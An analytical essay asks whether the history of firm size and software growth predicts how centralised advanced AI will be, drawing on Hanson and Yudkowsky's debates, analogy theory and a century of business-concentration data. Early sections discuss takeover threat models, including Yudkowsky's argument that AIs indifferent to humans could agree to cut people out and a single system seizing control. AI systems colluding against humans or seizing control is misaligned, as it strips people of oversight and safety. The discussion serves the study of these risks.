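# Firm size and software growth as evidence about AI centralisation

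## The argument from firms and software to AI

People who forecast the effects of advanced AI disagree about how many systems will matter. Some expect one system, or a handful, to do or direct most of the work that AI does. Others expect many separate systems that trade, compete and keep each other in check. Both groups reason from things that have already grown large, mainly firms, software and living organisms.

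The best-known argument from such cases comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he asked whether AI will come in a few big lumps or in many small pieces, and he answered largely from the history of business. His argument has the following premises and conclusion.

1. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected capitalism to concentrate until one monopolist dominated each industry and the monopolists merged into a few giant firms. Many people found this plausible, and still do.
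2. Most scholars now reject it. Some activities are cheaper inside a large firm, but where no such reason applies, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.
3. Novice programmers make a similar mistake when they overestimate how easy it is to build a large program without internal structure.
4. Many people who worry about AI expect one unified system without much internal structure, and they treat the record of firms and software as irrelevant.
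5. Their expectation therefore deserves suspicion, because it resembles two earlier expectations that failed.

People can hold a belief out of habit and still be right, so the argument gives a reason to ask for better evidence of unified AI but doesn't show what AI will be like. In places Hanson went further and made claims about AI systems themselves. He wrote that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need a lot more. In the comments under the post, he added that biological, business and software systems have all shown similar patterns, which he thought made it very plausible that AI will too. These claims need different support. Old books and speeches can establish that people overestimated giant firms, but judging whether AI faces the same obstacle requires knowing what held those firms back.

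### Why the number of systems matters

Hanson was writing about catastrophic risk. Many researchers fear that a few agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) will take over the world, and that nobody will be able to inspect their beliefs and values. If one system dominates and has bad aims, no one else can stop it, whereas rivals of similar strength would have the means to resist and often a motive. Hanson noticed that people feel much the same about companies. Small firms seem easier to watch and more restrained by competition, so people worry more about what a few large firms might do if they coordinate in private. The post responded to a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed dividing AI into many services with narrow tasks.

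Having many AIs would not guarantee safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated Hanson in 2008, argued that even if no AI pulls ahead of the others, AIs as a group could pull ahead of humans. If they did not care about people, they would all gain from agreeing to cut out the slow and defenceless humans, and he thought they would find it trivial to reach such an agreement. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating one group of participants. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes this exchange. Hanson's answer assumes that AIs could not easily keep the institutions for themselves and shut humans out, and the sizes of firms and programs are not evidence for or against that assumption.

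### Four senses of centralisation

"Centralisation" can mean several things that vary separately, as a chain of shops illustrates. *Scope* is the range of tasks that one unit performs. A shop may sell only shoes, or it may sell food, medicine and furniture. *Ownership* is how many organisations own the shops in a town. *Control* is how many people separately decide what the shops do. A chain with a single owner may let each manager set prices or may set them all at head office. *Internal structure* is how modular a shop is, meaning how far it consists of parts with limited connections between them, so that staff can refit the bakery without closing the pharmacy.

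These can occur in almost any combination. Twenty department stores with twenty owners have broad scope and dispersed ownership. If one pricing service sets prices for all twenty, ownership is still dispersed but control over prices is centralised. In AI, a dozen companies could each sell a model that performs thousands of tasks, or one company could own hundreds of narrow systems. Many running copies of one model might follow instructions from a million different users or from a single user.

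Hanson's premises concern different senses of "centralisation". Marx and Engels made a prediction about ownership, while the novice programmer's mistake is about internal structure. The AI that Hanson's opponents expect has broad scope and little internal structure, and in the catastrophic version it also gains control of nearly everything. The number of firms in an industry therefore bears most directly on how many companies will supply AI. Using it to predict whether one system will perform many tasks requires a further argument about causes.

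### What makes firms large or small

Economists have a fairly well developed account of the causes. Large firms benefit from economies of scale, which exist when cost per unit falls as an organisation grows. A chain that pays £1 million a year for a stock-control system spends £100,000 per shop if it has ten shops and £10,000 if it has a hundred. But growth also raises coordination costs, which are the time, information and effort needed to make many people or parts act consistently. Head office has to find out what each shop needs, decide what to do and send instructions back, and with more shops it has more to find out and can make more mistakes. Large firms also suffer from the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acting on another's behalf has different aims and cannot be fully monitored. A shop manager may want an easy job, or a bigger shop than the owner would choose,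 and the owner of a hundred shops sees little of what happens in each one.

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1937) gave the standard explanation of where a firm ends and the market begins. On a market, prices direct production. A material moves to the use where it earns more, without anyone giving an order. Inside a firm, a worker moves between departments because a manager tells him to. Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production, and answered that using a market has costs. Buyers must discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves repeated bargaining, but a buyer cannot foresee exactly what she will want from a supplier in two years, so the contract can only describe the service in general terms. Employment deals with both difficulties because the worker agrees once, for a certain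 pay, to follow the employer's directions within limits, and the employer settles the details as they come up. Economists now call the costs of using the market "transaction costs", and Dourado, in *The Nature of the Firm*, describes the founder of a firm as someone who bets that she can save on them.

On this account, a firm grows when it brings in-house a transaction it could have made on the market, and shrinks when it gives one up. Business scholars call this choice "make or buy". *How Lumpy AI Services?* gives the usual rule that a firm does better to make things that need tight coordination with its core decisions, or that are hard to write a useful contract for with an outsider. A chain of shops might run its own lorries, since deliveries must follow stock decisions that change every day, but it will buy its light bulbs, which are easy to specify in advance.

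A firm stops gaining from expansion once an extra transaction costs as much to handle inside the firm as outside it. For growth to reach that limit, internal costs must rise as the firm gets larger. Coase quoted the economist Frank Knight, who argued that the hope of monopoly profit is a constant incentive to expand without limit, so an equally powerful loss of efficiency must come with size if competition is to survive. Coordination costs and the principal-agent problem are the natural candidates for that loss. Both come at least partly from people's limits and divided loyalties, so how far the argument applies to AI depends largely on whether these problems would affect AI as much.

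Some causes of firm size have little to do with efficiency. Coase observed that a sales tax falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same transfer inside one, which makes firms larger than they would otherwise be. Eight decades later, Hanson listed the same distortion among the things that enlarge technology companies, along with incentives to form patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and the lack of common-carrier rules (rules that make the owner of a network serve all customers) in new network industries. He thought that people who fear very large AI suppliers should make removing these distortions a priority. His list also complicates his analogy, because existing firms grew under particular laws and taxes, so their sizes are an imperfect guide to what efficiency alone would produce.

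### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the related question of whether one small project could overtake the rest of the world, which they called a local "foom". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's later description, in which a single AI system and its small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in AI software architecture, and then improve very quickly.

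Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools each help to improve the others. It keeps the improvements to itself and goes on improving until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of this. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the computer mouse to the public for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

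He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens when earlier wins make later wins easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows when competitors can copy one another, share standards, need each other's products or occupy different niches. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added another, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought that this speed, together with the way earlier wins make later wins easier, explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not.

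Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the framework but disagreed about AI. Hanson came to think that the dispute was about the relative importance of architecture (the most important and least modular features of a system) and content (its many small modular features). If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards and content, the whole industry may grow very fast without any single project getting far ahead. For one project to win, a few deep insights about architecture would have to account for most of the improvement. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought the necessary growth was over twenty orders of magnitude, or more than sixty doublings. Yudkowsky did not accept that figure. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude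 of improvement before it could build molecular machinery, and further growth after that.

Later developments count against parts of both positions. Hanson said it was "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence, and Yudkowsky said emphatically that he was not using neural networks. The large language models that followed are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of fairly raw text. But that text is human writing, which is consistent with Hanson's insistence that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of what humans already know.

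Neither man persuaded the other, and they debated again in 2011. The motion, as given in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson opposed it. In the 2019 post he distinguished this older question, whether innovation comes in large lumps, from Drexler's question of whether tasks come in large lumps. The answers can differ, because one project might win control with a highly modular system, or a dozen rivals might each own a system of very broad scope.

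### When an analogy counts as evidence

Yudkowsky objected more generally in 2008 that nothing in history resembles a self-improving AI closely enough to predict one. Hanson replied that every comparison leaves out details, and that one should ask whether it keeps the details that matter for its purpose. If a hammer and a mask have a similar texture and colour, for example, the resemblance matters for how the hammer would look on a wall but not for how hard it is to carry. Yudkowsky asked why such comparisons should be trusted. One can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because one knows what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second kind of reasoning can apply to cases that no one has seen before.

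Philosophers who study analogy have reached a requirement similar to Yudkowsky's without drawing his conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as starting with two things that are alike in certain known respects and concluding that a further feature of the better-known one plausibly belongs to the other too. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the "horizontal" relations in such an argument, which are the likenesses and differences between the two things, from the "vertical" relations, which connect the features within each thing and are often causal. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets may have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These likenesses were accurate, but they left out most of what makes the Earth habitable.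 In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann found that a synthetic compound similar in structure to morphine made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. His argument was stronger than Reid's because a drug's structure plausibly causes both effects.

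More recently, the philosopher Paul Bartha has judged analogies mainly by this link between the shared properties and the predicted one. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that he gives no rule for combining his criteria and that they rely on ambiguous words such as "causal" and "relevant". There is still no formula for calculating how probable a prediction is from the similarity between two cases.

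A workable test of the argument from firms to AI has three parts: firms must have stayed smaller than people expected, we must know why, and the same cause must be present in AI. If firms stay small because a manager can read only so many reports in a day, and an AI can read all of them, then the history of firms is weak evidence about AI. If they stay small because useful knowledge is scattered and hard for anyone to gather, including an AI, the analogy is much stronger. Yudkowsky applied the third part of the test in 2008. He wrote that human economies run into diminishing returns because of poor incentives, the difficulty of scaling organisations, regulation and taxes, and that none of these would plausibly carry over to a single mind. Hanson named a cause that might carry over, which is that anyone who improves something tends to take the easy gains first. An AI that improves itself would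 presumably do the same.

Hanson's appeal to biology, business and software together raises another difficulty. Three cases that agree look stronger than one, but the basic form of analogical argument has only one source, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not cover reasoning from several at once. Simple probability helps here. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, that the most capable AI systems will need a highly modular internal structure. Suppose also that each analogy, taken alone, doubles the odds. If the pattern has a separate cause in each of the three cases, the effects multiply:

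2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of about 67%. If a single cause produced all three patterns, the second and third cases add nothing, because anyone who understood the first would have expected them whatever AI turns out to be like. The odds then only double to 2:4, or about 33%. If two of the cases share a cause and the third has its own, the odds quadruple to 4:4, or 50%.

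The limits of human minds are the obvious candidate for a shared cause. Managers can follow only so much of a company, and programmers can keep only so much of a program in their heads, so they divide companies and programs into smaller parts. An AI with a far larger working memory might escape both limits, and then even the single doubling would disappear. Human limits cannot explain how living things are organised, because no human designed them. The biological case therefore matters more to Hanson's argument than its brief appearance in a comment suggests, provided it passes the test itself.

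Peter McCluskey, whose review of Drexler's report Hanson quoted in the post, doubted that the business analogy explains the disagreement. He had considered the idea that people underrate decentralised AI because decentralised systems are hard to picture, just as many people came to tolerate markets only after a lot of evidence, such as the collapse of communism. He gave it little credence because neither Yudkowsky nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both prominent in warning about powerful AI, seemed especially prone to underestimate markets. Hanson thought it "crazy cultish" to put much weight on how well two people resist bias. In the comments, McCluskey generalised the point, saying he saw no strong correlation between people's attitudes to concentration in business and their attitudes to concentration in software. People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky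 works, tend to be comfortable with market forces yet expect software to be very centralised. One reply in the thread was that libertarians distrust large firms about as much as everyone else does, so liking markets doesn't protect them from the bias.

McCluskey was describing a small circle of people, and nobody in the exchange had a survey. Still, if one bias lay behind both expectations, people who held one should tend to hold the other, and he did not find this in the group that matters most to the dispute. His objection weakens the use of Marx and Engels to explain why some people expect unified AI. It does not settle whether coordination costs will limit AI as they limit firms, because that does not depend on who believes it. McCluskey thought that differing opinions about the relevance of past large software systems explained much more of the disagreement. He guessed that those opinions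 often depend on how much software a person has written, but admitted he had less evidence for this than he would like.

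## How concentrated business became after 1900

Hanson's argument starts from the historical claim that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, and that it did not. Economists have since assembled a century of tax records for the United States and similar series for ten other countries, which support part of this claim and count against the rest.

### What Marx predicted

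In 1867, Marx distinguished two ways a business can grow. It can reinvest its profits, which adds to a society's total capital, or it can absorb and ruin its rivals, which only moves existing capital into fewer hands. He called the second centralisation, which this report calls centralisation of ownership. He thought competition would drive it, because "one capitalist always kills many". *The Marxian Theory of Concentration*, a critique of this view, describes the supposed end point as a single gigantic enterprise spanning the world, which society could easily take over. Marx expected the workers to revolt before that happened.

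According to the same critique, Marx conflated the concentration of establishments, enterprises and fortunes. A grocery chain with 500 small shops is a large enterprise made of small establishments, and if a pension fund with a million members owns it, it is not one person's fortune. An early draft of *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2024) notes that household inequality did not necessarily rise in the countries and periods in which production became more concentrated. Hanson's premise is about enterprises, so the relevant evidence is the size of firms.

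Hanson's claim that people overestimate giant firms has at least one prominent exception, Adam Smith. Smith thought that large companies would be impossible to govern, because managers handling other people's money would always be negligent and wasteful. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026), the final version of the study, points out that large companies survived and prevailed anyway. Smith had identified a real principal-agent problem but overestimated how much it would limit firms.

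### The American merger wave

Around 1900, an American could easily have believed that Marx was right about the concentration of business. Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, had raised its share of the American petroleum industry from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. Lamoreaux argues in *The Problem of Bigness* (2019) that efficiency does not explain this rise. Standard's refineries were large, but a much smaller company could have refined oil just as cheaply. Its advantage came from the railways. In 1872 they planned to give a chosen group of refiners discounts on their own freight, plus a payment for every barrel a competitor shipped. The plan collapsed within months, but while it was still a threat, Rockefeller persuaded the other refiners in Cleveland to sell out to him. Standard was then big enough to demand its own discounts, and it used them to buy most of the remaining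 independents.

Manufacturers in many other industries combined soon afterwards. About 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations, according to Naomi Lamoreaux's standard history, *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* (1985). On her conservative estimate, a third of the combinations began with more than 70% of their market and half with more than 40%.

Lamoreaux argues that this merger wave was not inevitable. Manufacturers had built expensive mass-production plants, many of them during rapid growth after 1887, and a deep depression began in 1893. Owners did better to keep these plants running at low prices than to leave them idle, so prices collapsed. Manufacturers agreed to hold prices up, but the agreements kept failing. When the stock market recovered at the end of the decade, they merged whole industries to stop the competition.

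Most of the combinations did not stay dominant. When they raised prices, new firms entered and took their customers, and Lamoreaux found that most combinations were less efficient than these rivals. She also cites a 1935 study by Shaw Livermore, who followed the earnings of 136 mergers that had looked powerful enough to influence their markets. He judged 37% of them complete failures and only 44% successes. This is good evidence for one of Hanson's premises. The owners had merged to control prices, but most of the combinations gained no lasting cost advantage from size and lost to smaller firms.

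The largest combination was US Steel, whose share of the American steel market fell from two-thirds in 1901 to one-third by the 1930s. McCraw and Reinhardt attribute the decline to weaknesses in the company's organisation and to its chairman, Elbert Gary, who wanted stable prices and feared antitrust suits. Lamoreaux nevertheless counts US Steel among the few combinations that kept their position, because its control of iron ore let it lead a small group of producers for decades. Both accounts can be right, since a company can lose half its market share and still be the leader.

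Firms that grew large by doing something new kept their market share better than the merged manufacturers did. In the 1870s, traders shipped live cattle east by rail and butchers slaughtered them locally. Gustavus Swift slaughtered the cattle in the Midwest instead and sent the beef east in refrigerated cars, so he also had to build ice stations along the line and find wholesalers at the other end. Only competitors rich enough to copy the whole system could survive against him. By 1887 Swift and three others supplied about 85% of the dressed beef sold across state lines, and the top five firms still had 81% in 1916–17. They had also fixed prices among themselves, so efficiency does not fully explain their record. But their system had a real economy of scale, which most of the merged manufacturers lacked.

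By the 1920s the largest firms had become much harder to dislodge. Richard Edwards, in a comparison reported by Lamoreaux, looked at the hundred largest firms in 1903 and the hundred largest in 1919. Two-thirds of the first group liquidated or lost real assets within two decades, while more than 90% of the second group at least kept the real value of their assets for half a century. The survivors had learned to protect themselves with brands, research laboratories, and control of their suppliers and distributors. The quick failure of the early combinations is therefore a poor guide to how big firms fared later.

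### A century of tax records

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, using American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. The tax authority sorts corporations into size bands and publishes the number in each band and their combined assets, sales or profits, but not figures for individual companies.

The share of the top 1% has to be estimated from these bands. Suppose there are 100,000 corporations, so the top 1% is 1,000. If the highest band holds 600 and the next holds 2,000, the calculation includes all 600 and estimates how much belongs to the largest 400 of the next 2,000. Kwon and colleagues estimated this by fitting a curve to the bands. They also tried a different curve and a simple method that adds up the bands directly, and the three sets of results had correlations above 0.99.

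Between 1931 and 2018, the top 1% of corporations' share of all corporate assets rose from 70% to 97%, and the top 0.1%'s share rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1% by sales had 60% of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018, and the top 1% by net income had 60% of all corporate net income in 1918 and 79% in 1974. These series exclude partnerships and sole traders, but Kwon and colleagues found similar trends in the years for which they could include them.

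Concentration rose at different times in different industries. This table shows the average share of corporate assets held by the top 1% of corporations in each decade, based on figures from Kwon and colleagues.

| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 59% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
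| Wholesale and retail trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Construction | 42% | 34% | 43% | 49% | 63% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 36% | 31% | 41% | 47% |

Large firms gained most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and most in services and trade afterwards. In agriculture they had gained much less even by the 2010s. The order of the sectors hardly changed in eighty years, which suggests that the kind of work a firm does has a lasting effect on how much it gains from size. An analogy between AI and business as a whole is therefore crude, because farming and manufacturing would lead to different predictions.

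"The top 1%" sounds like a handful of companies, but the United States has a great many corporations. Kwon and colleagues count 463,000 in 1930 and 5,814,000 in 2010, so the top 1% contained:

1930: 0.01 × 463,000 = 4,630 corporations

2010: 0.01 × 5,814,000 = 58,140 corporations

A small proportion of corporations held nearly all corporate assets, but even the top 0.1% contained about 5,800 corporations in 2010.

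As the number of firms grows, the top 1% includes more of them, so its share can rise even if the new companies are tiny and barely active and no existing business has changed. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the top 1% as a share of the top 10%. New tiny firms enlarge both groups in the same proportion, so they should have little effect on this ratio, and it rose too. Where records exist, the share held by a fixed number of firms also rose. The hundred largest manufacturers held around 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s.

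Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the very largest firms, such as the top twenty in the country, tend to find smaller increases in concentration. They cite the economist Lawrence White's earlier observation that being relatively large seems to bring benefits, but people may exaggerate the advantages of being gigantic. This matters for Marx's prediction because a process that ended in one enterprise should show up most strongly among the largest firms.

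Historians had not always seen a trend. Lamoreaux wrote in 2019 that overall concentration changed remarkably little in the decades after the merger wave, and her sources showed no clear movement up or down. The disagreement is partly about dates. In the table, the share for all corporations rises by only two points between the 1930s and the 1950s and by another eleven by the 1970s, so a study that stops in the 1950s would miss most of the increase. The result also depends on the measure. In an average that counts every manufacturing industry equally, the share of the top four firms barely changed between 1963 and 1982, while the share of the top twenty rose more clearly. Lamoreaux's account is harder to reconcile with the share of the hundred largest manufacturers, which more than doubled after 1909.

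### Why sales and employment diverged

To check whether the American trend had purely American causes, such as a change in the law, Ma and colleagues looked for comparable records elsewhere and found them for ten more market economies. In the countries with sales data, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. The US National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026) puts the top 1%'s share by 2020 at roughly 73% in Germany and nearly 87% in Switzerland. In South Korea, which industrialised later, the hundred largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing output rose from about 20% in the early 1970s to 45% in the early 2010s.

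By contrast, the 1% of firms with the most employees had roughly half of all employees throughout the twentieth century, and their share barely changed in most countries with data. In the United States, Kwon and colleagues found a modest rise, from 55% in 1979 to around 60% in the 2010s.

A small imaginary economy shows how a tiny fraction of firms can employ half the workforce. Of its 1,111 firms, a thousand employ 10 people each, a hundred employ 100, ten employ 1,000 and one employs 10,000. Firms in each group are ten times as large as those in the group before, but there are a tenth as many, so each group employs 10,000 people and the total is 40,000. The eleven largest firms, about 1% of all firms, employ 20,000 people, or half the workforce.

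The number of firms falls by a constant proportion with each step up in size, a pattern economists call a Pareto distribution. Real firms fit it closely enough that Kwon and colleagues used Pareto curves to fill in the gaps between their size bands, though they let the curve's steepness vary across the distribution. The pattern doesn't suggest that firms have a natural size. Very small and very large firms exist together, and few firms are close to the average size.

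Now suppose that sales in the same economy rise twentyfold with each step instead of tenfold. The small firms sell £1 million each, the next group £20 million, the next £400 million and the largest £8 billion:

Total sales: £1bn + £2bn + £4bn + £8bn = £15bn

Share of the top eleven firms: (£4bn + £8bn) / £15bn = 80%

The same eleven firms have half the workers and four-fifths of the sales. (The example exaggerates the single largest firm, which takes more than half of all sales. In the real American economy it takes about the 1,000 largest companies to reach half of all revenue.)

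If 1% of firms employ 50% of workers, the average firm in that group has 50 times as many workers as the average firm overall. The largest firms by employees stayed at about that multiple. The top 1% by sales went from 50% to 80% of total sales, so their average sales rose from 50 to 80 times those of the average firm. The two rankings need not contain exactly the same firms, but large firms came to produce a greater share of output without employing a greater share of people.

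Ma and colleagues suggest that automation is the reason. Machinery became cheaper over time, and large firms can more easily afford the upfront cost of automating a process. They can then expand by adding equipment, with few extra workers. Capital per worker in the United States has risen much more in manufacturing than in wholesale and retail trade, as we would expect if automation is the reason. Trade, where there has been less scope for automation so far, is also the exception to the stable employment pattern. Its largest firms raised their share of workers almost as much as their share of sales.

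If the difficulty of coordinating people limits firms' size, large firms should find it easier to add output than to add staff, and in manufacturing they did. This is consistent with such a limit but does not prove that one exists, since cheap machinery would have had a similar effect without it. Retail shows that any limit on staff is not absolute. A chain can perhaps take on more people easily because each new shop works much like the last, so head office has less to learn about it. The history of human firms cannot rule out that firms staffed by AI would escape the limit, because output became far more concentrated while employment did not.

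### National size and local competition

A firm's share of national sales can grow while customers in each town get more choice. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one separately owned grocer. Each grocer has 10% of national sales and a local monopoly. A chain then opens a shop in every town and wins half the customers in each. It now has 50% of national sales, but the largest share in any one town has fallen from 100% to 50%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that something like this may have happened as large firms expanded into more places and more products.

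Figures for narrow industries also look much less dramatic than the national ones. *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes stricter antitrust policy, uses census data on 851 American industries. The four largest firms in an industry had on average 34.3% of its sales in 2002 and 35.3% in 2017. They had more than 80% in only 35 industries. Concentration rose in 55% of industries and fell in the rest.

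Studies of other periods find larger increases. Equitable Growth (2017), published by another Washington think tank, reports work by David Autor and colleagues on 676 industries between 1982 and 2012. The average share of the top four firms rose from 38% to 43% in manufacturing and from 24% to 35% in finance. These figures do not directly contradict ITIF's, which start twenty years later and weight every industry equally. In both sets of figures, the top four firms are well short of controlling the average industry.

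A large share of sales also does not prove that a firm has market power, meaning the ability to keep prices well above costs. Ma and colleagues give the example of a modest rental company that has a near-monopoly in one Chicago neighbourhood, and probably more market power there than most Walmart stores have. Over the century that Kwon and colleagues studied, concentration kept rising, but profits as a share of sales rose and fell without a lasting trend. If size had mainly given firms the power to overcharge, profit margins should have risen too.

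Grullon, Larkin and Michaely (2019), in *Are US Industries Becoming More Concentrated?*, report that concentration rose in more than 75% of American industries over two recent decades, and that profit margins were higher where it rose most. ITIF objects that many of these increases started from very low levels. In furniture retailing, for example, the top four firms' share roughly tripled, but only to 19.4%. That objection does not explain the higher margins. Market power may well have grown in some industries since the 1980s, but the century-long rise in firm size is not good evidence of it.

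Both the national and the local figures matter for the argument about AI. A buyer of AI services who wants alternatives cares about the number of suppliers in that market. Someone who worries about a few organisations gaining control over the economy or the government cares about the total size of those organisations, even if each faces competition everywhere it operates.

### Antitrust law and other causes

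In the comments under Hanson's post, one reader argued that Marx had been right about the 1890s, when American workers were poor and firms highly concentrated, and that trade unions and government action later changed this. The reply was that concentration in 1890 was vastly smaller than Marx had envisioned, and that economists and historians disagreed with the reader about what determines firm size. The reader conceded that concentration never reached Marx's extremes but asked how it compared with 1960. He was told it was "modestly higher" than in 1960, but that answer was about the present, and he clarified that he meant 1890.

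There are no reliable figures for the whole economy before 1918, so tax records cannot settle how concentration around 1900 compares with later decades. The nearest evidence is from manufacturing, where the hundred largest firms had a far higher share by the 1970s than in 1909. This counts against the idea that unions and government had made the economy less concentrated, although many individual industries did become less concentrated as the merged firms lost market share. The claim that concentration is "modestly higher" than in 1960 is roughly fair for narrow industries but too weak for the economy as a whole, where the top 1% of corporations increased their share of sales by about twenty percentage points between 1959 and 2018.

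Antitrust law changed the way firms could grow. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and in 1911 the Supreme Court used it to break up Standard Oil and American Tobacco. The Clayton Act of 1914 then banned mergers between competitors when the effect would be to reduce competition substantially. As Lamoreaux explains, a firm could no longer buy all its rivals as Standard had done, though it could still grow by innovating. This complicates any test of Marx's prediction about where unrestrained competition would lead, because from 1914 American law blocked the most direct route to the outcome he described. Antitrust law was not the only limit on concentration, since many of the merged firms were already losing customers to new competitors in the first decade of the century.

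Antitrust law might also explain why large firms gained ground again. Equitable Growth argues that policy changes allowed ever-larger firms to emerge. According to Lamoreaux, officials from the late 1930s treated size itself as a problem and persuaded courts to act even against firms that had not behaved unfairly. In the 1970s courts began to accept the view of the "Chicago School", a group of economists and lawyers who thought courts should consider only whether consumers had been harmed. The timing fits the later rise in concentration in services and retail, but it fits manufacturing poorly. The top 1% of manufacturers raised their share of assets from 70% in the 1950s to 85% in the 1970s, when enforcement was still strict. American policy also cannot explain why large firms gained ground in Germany and Switzerland.

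Other popular explanations also fit the timing poorly. Foreign trade did not grow relative to the American economy in the first half of the century, and globalisation accelerated only around the 1970s, after much of the rise in manufacturing concentration. Economists have also proposed low interest rates and an ageing population, but mostly to explain the decades since 1980. Ma and colleagues conclude that forces common to many countries must have played a part. The most natural candidate is technology that gives large firms an advantage. Their 2024 draft also suggested that better technology may have made it easier for a large organisation to gather knowledge once scattered among many people. If so, one of the obstacles to very large firms has been shrinking for a century. They think the exact mechanism is hard to establish, and executives' own reasons for wanting larger companies may also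 have contributed.

The United States has millions of corporations. The largest thousand or so account for half of all revenue, and the four leaders in a typical industry sell about a third of its output, so a few firms do not run everything. Large firms have still gained ground for a century, in many countries and under different laws. Hanson can fairly use this history against a forecast that competition alone will soon leave one owner of all AI, but not to show that ownership will stay as dispersed as it starts. The same history would lead us to expect many suppliers of very unequal size, with the larger ones gradually increasing their share.

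## Managers who enlarge their firms beyond efficient size

Coase's account of firm size assumes that a firm stops growing when further growth no longer pays. A commenter on Hanson's post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, doubted this. The commenter argued that growth increases managers' power and wealth, and that managers decide whether a firm grows, so they can be expected to expand it even when expansion is inefficient. In the commenter's view, many executives are in "the *empire* business" instead of the profit business.

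If the reader was right, some firms are large because of their managers' ambitions, so their existence does not show that large firms are efficient. The manufacturers who merged around 1900 to control prices also grew for a reason other than efficiency. AI organisations might likewise grow large even if small ones would work better.

### Why growth can suit managers better than owners

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how ownership and control of large American companies had separated. The shares had spread among so many people that often no shareholder owned enough to direct the company, so salaried managers ran it. Someone with 0.1% of the shares has little reason to spend months checking the managers' decisions, since 99.9% of any benefit goes to other people. Managers also bear little of the cost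 of their mistakes. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large public firms in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the company. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined the resulting losses, plus the cost of preventing them, as "agency costs".

The economist William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers maximise sales, as long as profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a chain makes a yearly profit of £10 million with 100 shops, £9 million with 130, £7 million with 160 and £3 million with 200. An owner would stop at 100 shops. If shareholders will accept any profit of at least £7 million, Baumol's manager opens 160. Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers pursue growth and that the threat of takeover restrains them. A manager who expands too fast lowers the share price so far that an outsider can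 profit by buying the company and dismissing him. In both theories, a firm's size depends on both its costs and how much waste its owners will tolerate.

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) pointed out that a company that can expand out of its own profits doesn't have to persuade outside investors that its plans are good. He thought the danger of overexpansion was greatest in companies with a lot of free cash flow, meaning cash left over after they have funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would do better to receive this cash, but paying it out shrinks the resources that managers control. Jensen added that managers' pay tended to rise with sales. Growth also creates the new senior posts that companies need if they reward middle managers with promotion.

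An acquisition can enrich a manager at her shareholders' expense. Suppose a company is worth £1 billion and its chief executive owns 1% of the shares. She has the company pay £360 million in cash for a business that was worth £300 million on its own. The combined company is harder to coordinate, so the business is worth only £280 million as part of it.

Buyer's shareholders: £280m − £360m = −£80m

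Seller's shareholders: £360m − £300m = +£60m

Both together: −£80m + £60m = −£20m

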